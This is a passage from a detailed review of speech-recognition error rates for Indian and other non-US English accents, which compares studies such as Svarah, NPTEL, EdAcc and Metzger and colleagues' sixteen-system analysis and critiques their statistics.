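For the small version of Whisper, β was 0.41. If distance was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's other regressions, expected WER was about 50% higher at the greatest distance than at the smallest. The p-values were below 0.001, but the regression adjusted for differences between collections but not between speakers. One collection had nearly 27,000 clips from 24 people, so treating the clips as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

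The relationship was reversed in Fair-Speech, a collection recorded by people living in the United States. Four listeners trying to tell its first-language and second-language speakers apart were right only 58.8% of the time. A first language may therefore be a poor guide to the accent of someone who has adopted local pronunciations. The score also measures how closely languages are related, not how similar they sound.

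### Predictions for Indian English

*Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) argues that there is "no technical barrier" to building a recogniser that works well for any accent. If that is right, enough suitable training data should close the error gap between accents, but some of it should remain if the distance between a speaker's first language and English limits accuracy.

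| Test | If training data is the cause | If language distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train on equal amounts of Indian and US speech | The gap nearly disappears | Indian speakers still get more errors |
| Train mostly on Indian speech | US speakers get more errors | Indian speakers still get more errors |
| Compare Hindi and Tamil speakers with equal training data | Similar error rates | More errors for Tamil speakers |
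| Test Indians who grew up speaking English | A gap remains if their accent was rare in training | Little or no gap |

The challenge organised by Shi and colleagues is close to the equal-hours test, and its results favour training data as the main cause of the Indian–US gap. The distance explanation also fits poorly with the results for Japanese and Korean speakers, who had fewer errors than Indian speakers even though Japanese and Korean are unrelated to English and Hindi is a distant relative. Chinese speakers had the most errors in every version, which is consistent with an effect of tone. But tone can't explain most of the Indian gap, because the most widely spoken Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, are not tonal.

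None of these experiments trained a recogniser mostly on Indian English and then tested it on Americans. The closest experiment used a French training set without speakers from France, and speakers from France still had the lower WER. That result may come from the pretrained model rather than any inherent difficulty in the other accents, so a fair test would need to change the pretraining data as well.

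Comparing Hindi and Tamil speakers would test the effect of linguistic distance from English within India, since Tamil, a Dravidian language, is unrelated to English, unlike Hindi. Researchers would need to know how much speech from each group was in the recogniser's training data. Indians who grew up speaking English would be a particularly useful test group because their first language is English, but their accent may be rare in the training data. Researchers can't identify these speakers from Common Voice's "India and South Asia" label, so they would need recordings labelled with each speaker's first language.

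## Open models on Indian English: Svarah, NPTEL lectures and EdAcc

Svarah, a collection of English speech from across India, labels every recording with the speaker's first language. Javed, Joshi and colleagues (2023), who introduced the dataset, found that the largest Whisper model's WER ranged from 4.5% for native Maithili speakers to 11.6% for native Bodo speakers.

The type of recording can matter even more. *"Allot?" Is "A Lot!"* (Bandodkar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested one wav2vec 2.0 model, trained on LibriSpeech, on three collections of Indian English. The model's WER was 4.6% for people narrating a story slowly and clearly, 34.3% for short clips from Svarah and 51.6% for lectures on YouTube. Some of the lecture clips had transcripts that didn't match the audio at all, which raised the YouTube figure.

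### Svarah: 19 first languages

Svarah has 9.6 hours of speech from 117 people in 65 districts, all fluent speakers of English as a second language. The researchers found them through a network of professional translators, so the collection leaves out both Indians who grew up speaking English and those who speak it less fluently. The speakers used a phone app to record 1.4 hours of Wikipedia sentences, 6.4 hours of unscripted answers to questions and 1.7 hours of everyday requests, such as ordering groceries or making a payment.

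Javed and colleagues tested six open models, one of them in three sizes, and the US and Indian versions of two commercial services. For comparison, they used LibriSpeech and the native English speakers in the Speech Accent Archive.

| System | Transcribed English training data | WER, Svarah | WER, native speakers in the Archive | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 438,000 hours | 7.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
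| Whisper medium | 438,000 hours | 8.3% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Whisper base | 438,000 hours | 13.6% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Nvidia Conformer | 24,500 hours | 14.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Data2Vec | 960 hours | 24.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 hours | 24.9% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| HuBERT | 960 hours | 25.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| WavLM | 100 hours | 33.7% | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Google, US version | Not public | 30.0% | 16.8% | – |
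| Google, Indian version | Not public | 20.7% | 63.7% | – |
| Azure, US version | Not public | 20.9% | 24.2% | – |
| Azure, Indian version | Not public | 21.3% | 30.1% | – |

LibriSpeech scores were a poor guide to performance on Svarah. Wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors than Whisper large on LibriSpeech but more than three times as many on Svarah. Model size doesn't explain this, because Whisper base is less than a quarter the size of wav2vec 2.0 and still made about half as many errors on Svarah. Javed and colleagues credit the variety of Whisper's training data. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the data is Indian English, so the benefit could come from Indian speech or from a wider range of speakers and microphones.

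The difference between a model's Svarah and LibriSpeech scores reflects more than accent. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, while most of Svarah is unscripted speech recorded on phones, with many Indian names and products. All the open models except Whisper were also trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings, which lowers their error rates on its test set. The Archive offers a fairer comparison because its 59 Indian speakers read the same passage as the native speakers. Javed and colleagues considered 59 speakers too few and didn't report error rates for them.

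Among the commercial systems, Google's Indian version made far fewer errors on Svarah than its US version, but Azure's Indian version was no better than its US one. Both Azure versions made more errors for the Archive's native speakers than for the Indian speakers. Javed and colleagues couldn't explain this because Microsoft doesn't publish the details of its models.

The published WERs by speaking style also need some care:

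| System | Labelled "read" | Labelled "extempore" | Everyday requests | All of Svarah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 6.2% | 7.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Nvidia Conformer | 12.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| Data2Vec | 21.7% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 24.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 22.8% | 23.4% | 34.6% | 24.9% |
| HuBERT | 23.3% | 25.3% | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| Google, Indian version | 21.3% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 20.7% |
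| Azure, US version | 24.0% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 20.9% |

The labels "read" and "extempore" (unscripted) are probably swapped. A system's overall WER should be close to its average across the three styles, weighted by hours. For Azure, the published labels give an average of 13.1%, far below its overall WER of 20.9%. Swapping the labels raises that average to 20.5% and brings the averages for all seven systems within half a point of their overall WERs. If the labels are wrong, the open models did slightly better on unscripted answers than on Wikipedia sentences, which have more unusual names and terms.

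All the open models did worst on everyday requests, which Javed and colleagues attribute to the brand names, bank names and document numbers in them. Whisper large's WER was four to five points higher on these requests than on other speech from the same people. Its Svarah and LibriSpeech scores differ by a similar amount, 4.5 points, so subject matter alone could produce a difference of that size.

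### Hindi, Tamil and the languages of the northeast

The first-language labels in Svarah provide a rough version of the Hindi–Tamil comparison that would help to separate linguistic distance from training data.

| First language | Whisper large | Nvidia Conformer | wav2vec 2.0 | Google, Indian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 4.5% | 11.6% | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| Hindi | 5.3% | 10.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
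| Tamil | 5.3% | 10.7% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| Malayalam | 8.1% | 14.7% | 23.7% | 24.9% |
| Nepali | 9.8% | 20.5% | 34.4% | 27.5% |
| Assamese | 10.1% | 21.4% | 32.3% | 20.6% |
| Bodo | 11.6% | 18.5% | 29.9% | 26.7% |

No system made more errors for Tamil speakers than for Hindi speakers, although Tamil is more distant from English. Speakers of Nepali and Assamese, which are related to English as Hindi is, had some of the highest error rates. These results count against linguistic distance as the main cause of the differences, although there are only about six speakers per language. Malayalam speakers had clearly higher error rates than Tamil speakers, even though the two languages are closely related. This could be due to differences between the individual speakers or their phones.

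Javed and colleagues point out that Nepali, Assamese and Bodo are languages of the northeast with little recorded speech. A shortage of English recordings from that region might directly affect an English recogniser, unlike a shortage of recordings in Assamese, but the study doesn't measure that.

Whisper had the smallest gap between its highest and lowest WERs across the 19 groups, at 7.1 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for wav2vec 2.0. In relative terms, however, Whisper's gap was larger than wav2vec 2.0's, with a highest WER 2.6 times its lowest, compared with 1.9 times.

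### NPTEL: 332 lecturers

Speakers within one profession differed less. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023) collected 9,860 lectures from NPTEL, an Indian government-funded programme of free online courses. The recordings total 8,740 hours and come from 332 lecturers at leading institutes. The paper compared YouTube's automatic captions with Whisper base's transcripts. Whisper had the lower median WER overall.

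The table gives median WERs. Rai and colleagues used the year in which a lecturer started teaching as a stand-in for age.

| Group | Share of lecturers | YouTube | Whisper base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| Men | 94.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| North India | 21.7% | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| West India | 8.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| East India | 35.2% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| South India | 34.7% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
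| Started by 1980 | 14.5% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Started 1981–1990 | 22.9% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Started 1991–2000 | 32.8% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| Started 2001 or later | 29.8% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

The differences by gender, region, teaching experience and speech rate were all significant at p < 0.001 for both systems. YouTube's median WER fell from 15.3% for slow lectures to 13.9% for fast ones. Whisper also did best on fast speech, but its published medians for the three speech rates (9.3%, 7.8% and 7.4%) can't be right, because its median for the whole collection, 11.8%, has to lie between the lowest and the highest of them.

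These p-values make the results look more certain than they are. Rai and colleagues treated each lecture as independent, although each lecturer gave about 30. The gender result is based on only about 18 women, whom the researchers identified by running a classifier on their names. They also used surnames to assign lecturers to regions when a CV didn't give a region.

Some of the differences may have little to do with accent. The longest-serving lecturers used more filler words and repetitions, and often wrote on blackboards, which added noise. Whisper's average WER was about 18% for computer science lectures and 10% for agriculture, a much larger difference than the 1.6 points between north and south. The study doesn't adjust for subject, and subject could explain the regional difference if more of the southern lecturers taught computer science.

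Slow speech may look worse partly because WER measures errors relative to the number of words spoken. YouTube's captions had 4.9 inserted words per hundred spoken words in slow lectures and 3.7 in fast ones. But slow lecturers spoke about 93 words a minute and fast ones about 144, so the captions had roughly 4.6 insertions a minute for slow lecturers and 5.3 for fast ones.

The study also reports a significant difference by caste for YouTube but not for Whisper, although the test statistic was larger for Whisper (16.4) than for YouTube (15.2). If YouTube's result was significant, Whisper's was too. The caste difference was less than one point for both.

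Rai and colleagues also tried a later DeepSpeech release than the one tested on the Artie Bias Corpus. Its median WER on the lectures was 96.4%, compared with 28.6% for a version of wav2vec 2.0. A rate that high suggests DeepSpeech failed on the recordings altogether, perhaps because they last nearly an hour, so the figure doesn't show how well the model recognised Indian accents.

### EdAcc: conversations between friends

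*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) describes EdAcc, a corpus of almost 40 hours of video calls between people who know each other. Participants described their own accents and reported where they had lived and which languages they spoke. Their answers included more than 40 English accents and 51 first languages.

| System | WER, EdAcc development set | WER, EdAcc test set | WER, clean LibriSpeech |
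|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 16.4% | 19.7% | 2.7% |
| Unnamed commercial service | 17.9% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 33.4% | 36.1% | 2.9% |

Sanabria and colleagues highlight Whisper's 19.7% WER as the best result. Whisper did best on the development set, but the commercial service had a slightly lower WER on the test set.

Accent accounts for only part of the 17-point difference between Whisper's EdAcc and LibriSpeech scores. EdAcc contains conversations, in which people hesitate, interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. The calling software also put both voices on one audio track, which made overlapping speech harder to transcribe. These problems affected the American speakers in EdAcc too.

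Comparing accents within EdAcc avoids the problem, because all its recordings are conversations. Sanabria and colleagues did this for conversations in which both people spoke the same variety, and found considerably higher error rates for Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. They chart the rates for these groups and for US English but don't give exact figures. The differences were largest for wav2vec 2.0. Each group's rate comes from very few calls, because the development set has only about 30 conversations, many of them between people with different accents.

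Before each call, both participants read aloud the passage used in the Speech Accent Archive. Comparing each person's reading with their conversation would show how many errors conversation adds, but Sanabria and colleagues don't report WERs for the readings.

### Psychiatric interviews

Poor recordings can raise error rates much further. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on interviews between doctors and patients at an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital. Staff recorded them on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. Six of the systems transcribed the 54 English recordings, out of 162 in total.

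| System | Open weights? | WER, English interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 14.2% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | No | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3n | Yes | 40.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 46.8% |
| Omnilingual ASR | Yes | 58.6% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | No | 74.6% |

Whisper's errors were mostly missing and added words. Its median deletion and insertion rates were each around 20%, compared with 9.5% for substitutions. Unfamiliar pronunciations usually cause substitutions, so noise, overlapping voices and long pauses probably caused much of the 46.8% error rate. The study has no US comparison group, so it can't show how much accent contributed. Gemini's figures are inconsistent, because its median deletion rate (18.6%) is higher than its total WER.

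Kumar and colleagues also compared regions, using transcripts from Saarika, a commercial model from the Indian company Sarvam. Its WER was 60.8% for English-speaking patients from western India, almost twice the rate for those from the south. As an explanation, the researchers suggest that western patients often use abbreviations, but the 60.8% figure comes from a single recording.

### Indian and US speakers in the same tests

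Two studies from 2026 compare recent open models on Indian and US speakers who did the same kind of task. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* used sentences read by Common Voice volunteers, including 511 clips with an Indian label. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) used unscripted customer-service calls in which 13 Indians and 14 speakers of general US English played the agents and customers. The language technology company AppTek commissioned the calls for this purpose and hadn't published them before, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

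Several of the models, including Qwen3-ASR from Alibaba, Canary-Qwen from Nvidia and Granite from IBM, connect an audio network to a large language model already trained on text. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published WERs.

| Model | Reading: US | Reading: Indian | Gap | Calls: US | Calls: Indian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.8% | 7.2% | 1.4 points | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.7 points |
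| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 7.8% | 2.0 points | 5.0% | 10.3% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 7.5% | 11.1% | 3.6 points | 5.6% | 11.0% | 5.4 points |
| Granite 2B | 8.3% | 10.4% | 2.1 points | 7.9% | 18.8% | 10.9 points |
| Granite 8B | 10.6% | 12.9% | 2.3 points | 7.5% | 15.7% | 8.2 points |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% | 19.0% | 11.5 points | 9.9% | 11.9% | 2.0 points |
| Parakeet v3 (Nvidia) | – | – | – | 5.5% | 9.7% | 4.2 points |
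| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | – | – | – | 6.2% | 9.4% | 3.2 points |

Every model in both tests except Whisper had a larger gap on the calls than on read speech. This could be because spontaneous speech differs more between accents than read speech does. But the two tests had different speakers, and some of the models may have been trained on other Common Voice recordings, or on the Wikipedia articles that supply most of the dataset's sentences.

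The calls also help separate the effects of conversation and accent, which EdAcc's overall figures combine. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 1.6% on clean LibriSpeech, 5.0% on the US calls and 10.3% on the Indian calls. Its WER thus rose about three points from audiobooks to US calls and another five from US to Indian calls. For Canary-Qwen, each step added about four points. These are rough estimates because the LibriSpeech scores come from the other study.

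Whisper's large gap on Common Voice comes mainly from insertions, which are words it output that nobody said. Insertions made up about half of its errors for Indian speakers, and without them its WER for these speakers would fall from 19.0% to about 9.4%. For one sentence, it output "the 1st day of" over and over. Such a loop can add dozens of words to one clip, so a small number of clips may have caused much of the gap.

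On the calls, Whisper's results depended heavily on how the audio was split. Its average WER across 14 accents was 10.7% when people marked the segments, 15.0% with the automatic tool used for the table and 42.9% with fixed 30-second pieces. Its 2.0-point gap might therefore be quite different if the audio were split another way.

Background noise can widen a small gap. When the researchers added moderate noise to the Common Voice clips, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers, while its WER for Canadians fell from 4.6% to 3.9%.

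Some models transcribe Indian speakers more accurately than people who grew up speaking English elsewhere. Five of the 12 models that Beck and colleagues tested made fewer errors for Indian speakers than for British ones. In *PAREDA*, the collection of technical discussions, two of three models did better on Indian monologues than on Australian ones.

A recogniser with a low WER can still get important words wrong. *Beyond WER* (2026) tested recognisers on conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America, and found the lowest WERs for India. On the Indian speech, Parakeet had a WER of 13.0% but correctly transcribed only 54% of names and other specific terms. Whisper had a WER of 9.6% and got 79% of those terms right. Qwen3-Omni, a larger Alibaba model, had the lowest WER of the three (7.1%) but got slightly fewer terms right than Whisper (77%).

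All 12 models in the call-centre test made more errors for Indian than for US speakers. The median gap was 5.3 points, and the gaps ranged from 2.0 to 22.0, the largest being for Whisper large-v2, an older model. The median ratio of Indian to US error rates was about 1.9, close to the 1.88 for DeepSpeech on the Artie Bias Corpus, though that figure compares character error rates on read sentences. A newer model won't necessarily have a smaller gap, since Metzger and colleagues found no reliable decline across systems released between 2021 and 2025. Beck and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with so few speakers in each group, one or two people could noticeably change a model's gap.

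The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, added private Indian and US test sets in May 2026, with both read and unscripted speech. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the site publishes one average for US accents and another for all other accents combined. It withholds the scores for individual sets to stop developers from tuning their models to a particular accent, so readers can't calculate the Indian–US gap.

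## Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025: has the gap closed?

Since Mozilla stopped developing DeepSpeech, other developers have released much larger recognisers trained on far more speech. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and found a statistically significant decline in the accent gap on only two of the datasets. Newer systems therefore don't reliably have smaller gaps, but the study can't show whether larger models and more data would reduce them.

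### Why larger models might close the gap

The gap could close without special effort, because a larger model can learn more pronunciations and a larger collection of recordings will probably include more speakers of every accent.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, tested the effect of size by training otherwise similar models with between 0.25 and 18 billion weights, or parameters. All of them learned from the same 180,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Increasing the size from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters lowered the average WER from 59% to 45% for the 50 languages with the least training speech. On six English collections, the average fell from 12.1% with the smallest model to 6.3% with the 9-billion one. For each language, the error rates closely followed a curve of the form

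WER = β × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. Because α is negative, each doubling of model size cuts errors by the same percentage. If two accents had the same α, the gap in points would shrink as models grew, but the gap ratio would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues found that larger models transcribed Taiwanese Mandarin, a minority variety in their data, more accurately, but they didn't test English accents. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right written characters, and small models already recognised the sounds well. With the model fixed at 1 billion parameters, adding more of the same kind of recordings soon stopped helping some languages, including Korean and Polish. Error rates in those languages then fell when the researchers added recordings from a new source.

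*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) addresses the question more directly. Larger versions of Whisper made fewer errors for second-language speakers under every fine-tuning method tested, and the choice of method mattered less as the models grew. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap is smaller, because first-language speakers may benefit as much from larger models.

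*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* allows a comparison of both groups, because it covers several sizes of the same models on Common Voice clips.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | US WER | Indian WER | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (small, medium, large-v3) | 0.2 → 0.8 → 1.5 | 11.5% → 8.8% → 7.5% | 17.6% → 13.2% → 19.0% | 6.1 → 4.4 → 11.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 → 1.7 | 7.5% → 5.8% | 11.1% → 7.8% | 3.6 → 2.0 |
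| Granite | 2 → 8 | 8.3% → 10.6% | 10.4% → 12.9% | 2.1 → 2.3 |

The larger Qwen3-ASR model was clearly better for Indian speakers and had a smaller gap. Whisper followed the same pattern from small to medium, but large-v3's repetition loops make its Indian WER very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5% to 43.5%. The larger Granite model did worse for both groups, though its confidence intervals overlap with the smaller model's. Size helped in some cases, but three model families are too few to establish a general rule.

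### Eight datasets from four collections

Metzger and colleagues wanted recordings that none of the systems' developers had used for testing. The recordings also needed accent labels and a comparison group of first-language speakers. The researchers considered 39 collections and used four, which they divided into eight datasets.

| Collection | Datasets | What the speakers said | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
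| Speech Accent Archive | 1 | The same short passage | At least 20 for each of 12 first languages |
| L2-ARCTIC | 2 | Sentences from old books; a story told from pictures | 24 second-language speakers, four for each of six first languages |
| OpenSLR83 | 1 | Short prepared sentences | Volunteers from six British and Irish regions |
| ALLSSTAR | 4 | *The Little Prince*; the Universal Declaration of Human Rights; two lists of sentences from a hearing test | 102 second-language speakers of 21 languages and 26 first-language speakers |

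The researchers tracked the error gap between the worst-recognised accent and the standard one (southern British in OpenSLR83, US in the other datasets) across systems from DeepSpeech to Omnilingual, which Meta released in November 2025.

The average gap over the whole period ranged from 9 points, for Irish English in OpenSLR83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. These averages include the oldest systems, so they overstate the gap in recent ones. Metzger and colleagues put the gap for some of the latest systems at about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

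As in Parekh's test of wav2vec 2.0, picking out the worst accent inflates the gap, and ALLSSTAR has only about five speakers per language. If 21 groups were equally easy to recognise, but chance typically moved each group's average by 4 points in either direction, the highest average would tend to be 7 or 8 points above the true one. Variation of that size couldn't produce a 26-point gap by itself, but it could account for much of a 10-point one. The effect also grows with the number of accents, so gaps in ALLSSTAR aren't comparable with those in L2-ARCTIC.

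Some comparisons have more specific problems. All the Irish speakers in OpenSLR83 are men, while half the clips from southern England come from women, so the Irish gap may partly reflect gender. In L2-ARCTIC, one Vietnamese speaker with a WER 40 points above the other three would raise the group's average by 10 points. The unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC had no US speaker, so one of the researchers recorded the picture story for comparison. Every gap in that part therefore depends on how clearly one person spoke and on that person's microphone, which makes the 20-point figure for unscripted speech the least reliable in the study.

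### A decline in two datasets

Metzger and colleagues tested for a trend by correlating the systems' rank by release date with their rank by gap size. A rank correlation of −1 would mean every new system had a smaller gap than the one before, and 0 would mean no consistent trend. The correlation was −0.75 for OpenSLR83 and −0.60 for L2-ARCTIC's scripted sentences, both statistically significant. It was not significant for the other six datasets.

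The choice of the worst accent matters less here, because the researchers compared the same accent with the standard one across all 16 systems. But with only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a slow or uneven decline. The eight results also aren't independent, because the same people recorded all four ALLSSTAR datasets, and nearly all the L2-ARCTIC speakers appear in both of its parts.

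The gap remained even in the two datasets where it declined. In L2-ARCTIC, the later of two Qwen-Audio models from Alibaba recognised Vietnamese speakers best but still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew with each of the last three releases, and Omnilingual's was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

### Mean degradation

Metzger and colleagues suspected that the gap persisted because new systems often do worse than old ones on minority accents. They measured this with mean degradation, the average rise in WER across all pairs of systems in which the later one had the higher WER.

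Suppose four systems, in order of release, have these error rates for two accents:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 21% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Accent B | 7% | 4% | 6% | 3% |

WER rose in only one of the six pairs, between systems 2 and 3, so the mean degradation is 6 points for accent A and 2 points for accent B. The measure excludes all the improvements, even though both accents ended with less than half their original error rate.

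The study's 16 systems make 120 pairs. Mean degradation was higher for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and significantly higher in six.

| Dataset | Minority accent | Mean degradation, minority accent | Mean degradation, standard accent | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points | Yes |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points | Yes |
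| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points | No |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.4 points | No |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | Yes |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.2 points | Yes |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore | 11.8 points | 2.3 points | Yes |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore | 14.1 points | 2.7 points | Yes |

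The near tie in the Speech Accent Archive comes from the first version of Whisper, which did unusually badly on US speakers there.

An accent can have a higher mean degradation because its error rate was already high, rather than because new systems neglect it. In the example above, system 3 made 50% more errors than system 2 for both accents, but the rise in points was three times as large for accent A because its error rate started three times as high. Metzger and colleagues selected the accents with the most errors, so larger rises in points were likely. On *The Little Prince*, Vietnamese speakers' mean degradation was 1.4 times that of US speakers, while their average WER was 26 points higher. Unless US speakers had an average WER of nearly 60%, Vietnamese speakers' rises were smaller relative to their usual error rate.

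The selection also favours accents on which one or two systems failed completely, because a failure raises both the average WER and the mean degradation. The rankings of all the accents avoid this problem. In the seven datasets with a US comparison, US speakers always had one of the three lowest mean degradations, out of as many as 22 accents. An earlier version of Metzger and colleagues' paper gave somewhat different ranks, but US speakers were in the lowest three there too. This is good evidence that rises are smaller in points for US speakers than for most other groups, but it is unclear whether they are also smaller in proportion.

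The largest single rise was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, on the second hearing-test list. It occurred between Whisper large-v2 (December 2022) and Meta's MMS (May 2023). On the first list, the rise between the same two systems was 45 points. The sentences are short, and in one like "he is washing his face with soap", 65 points would mean four or five more wrong words. MMS often output strings that aren't English words. For example, it transcribed a Korean speaker's "please call Stella, ask her to bring these things" as "please costella escr to bring these things".

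### Systems built for different purposes

The 65-point rise is between systems from different companies, Whisper and Meta's MMS, so it doesn't mean that an update made a product worse. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard tests.

The same problem affects the end of the timeline. On unscripted L2-ARCTIC speech, Omnilingual's WER for Korean speakers was 15.4 points higher than that of Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, released four months earlier. But Canary-Qwen transcribes only English, while Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report average WERs on standard English tests of 5.63% for Canary-Qwen, 7.44% for Whisper large-v3 and 8.14% for a version of Omnilingual, which ranked 53rd. They also found that English accuracy fell when Nvidia extended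 its models to more languages. For instance, extending Canary 1B from four languages to 25 raised its average English WER from 6.50% to 7.15%.

Some of Omnilingual's errors have little to do with accent. In one example from Metzger and colleagues, a Korean speaker began "ok uh I can see skyscrapers". Omnilingual left out the "ok", which standard scoring counts as an error, and wrote "skyscripers". Only the second mistake could come from pronunciation.

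Metzger and colleagues accept that the systems had different aims. They wanted to know how well the field as a whole serves speakers of minority accents, and a comparison across companies is reasonable for that purpose. Someone who picks the newest well-known recogniser may get worse transcripts than before. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because size, training data, design and purpose all differ between systems. A fairer measure of progress would be the lowest WER available for each accent at each date, since users can keep an older system if it works better for them.

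Canary-Qwen specialises in English, so its purpose doesn't explain why its WER for Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince* was 10.1 points higher than that of Whisper large-v2, which was more than two years older. Canary-Qwen transcribed one speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

### Which accents developers test

Metzger and colleagues argue that developers notice when a new system gets worse for US speakers because every set of standard tests includes them. To find out how often developers test other accents, the team reviewed the papers for the ten families that the 16 systems belong to. Of the 61 evaluations on English or multilingual test sets in those papers, 12 used a set whose makers had considered accent variety. Whisper had the most, with 4 of 14, followed by Canary-Qwen with 3 of 9. WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual had none.

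The count contains some mistakes. For Mozilla's DeepSpeech, the researchers cite a 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, a different recogniser made by the Chinese company Baidu. They also list Common Voice, which didn't exist until 2017, among its test sets. Without DeepSpeech, the count is 10 of 55, still just under a fifth.

If anything, the count is generous, because it includes collections of business calls and meetings whose speakers have varied accents, even if the developers published only one average for everyone. An average can hide a large change in a small group. If speakers with one accent make up 5% of the words in a test and their WER rises by 20 points, the overall WER rises by only 1 point. In March 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard ranked systems by their average WER across datasets and gave no scores by accent.

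Good results on public tests can also exaggerate general progress. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) examined 11 models from the leaderboard, using recordings of speeches in the European Parliament. The researchers tested whether models transcribed names and numbers that had been silenced in the audio, and whether they reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the models showed signs of fitting to public tests in at least one such test. This is a good reason to use less familiar recordings, as Metzger and colleagues did, although some developers may still have trained on those recordings.

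None of this proves that the choice of tests caused the accent gap. Canary-Qwen did worse than an older system for Nkore speakers, even though its developers used more accent-related test sets than most. To test the cause directly, developers would have to check one group of models for accent errors before release but not another, and then compare the results.

### Error rates for minority accents

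Transcripts can improve for speakers of every accent even if the gap between accents remains. Metzger and colleagues show the error rates for each accent only in charts, but their description of the L2-ARCTIC results indicates some progress. The system with the lowest WER for Vietnamese speakers was the 13th of the 16 to be released, so the best available result improved well after the first Whisper release.

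*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* gives exact figures for Indian speakers in Common Voice. A large version of wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 design, had a WER of 25.2% for Indian speakers and 16.4% for US speakers when trained on LibriSpeech. Canary-Qwen had 7.2% and 5.8%. Errors for Indian speakers fell by about 70%, while the gap shrank from 8.8 points to 1.4 and the ratio from 1.54 to 1.23. That ratio is much lower than on unscripted calls, where Canary-Qwen still made 1.6 times as many errors for Indian speakers.

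Metzger and colleagues didn't calculate a similar gap for the Hindi speakers in L2-ARCTIC and ALLSSTAR because that group never had the highest average WER. In Fair-Speech, which was recorded by people living in the United States, the WER for native Hindi speakers was 32.6% with wav2vec 2.0, 2.6% with Whisper large-v3 and 3.7% with the larger Qwen3-ASR model. All nine models made fewer errors for Hindi speakers than for native English speakers, but the comparison is misleading because Black speakers, for whom every model had its highest error rate, made up a disproportionate share of the native English group.

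Recent systems also differ widely on the same accent. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten hours of unscripted YouTube speech for each of six English accents. For Indian speakers, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 7.0% and Whisper large-v3 had 7.9%, but a smaller version of Omnilingual had 21.7%, although it is two years newer than Whisper. Scottish speakers had the highest WER with 12 of the 15 systems, and their WER ranged from 24% to 54% across all 15. The benchmark doesn't include US speakers, so its results can't show how much of the error came from accent and how much from the recordings.

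## How gaps are reported and compared across studies

A published accent gap depends on which release the researchers tested, how they counted errors and how they averaged them. Papers that cite the result often omit these details and sometimes get them wrong. The DeepSpeech result is an example.

### Citations of the DeepSpeech result

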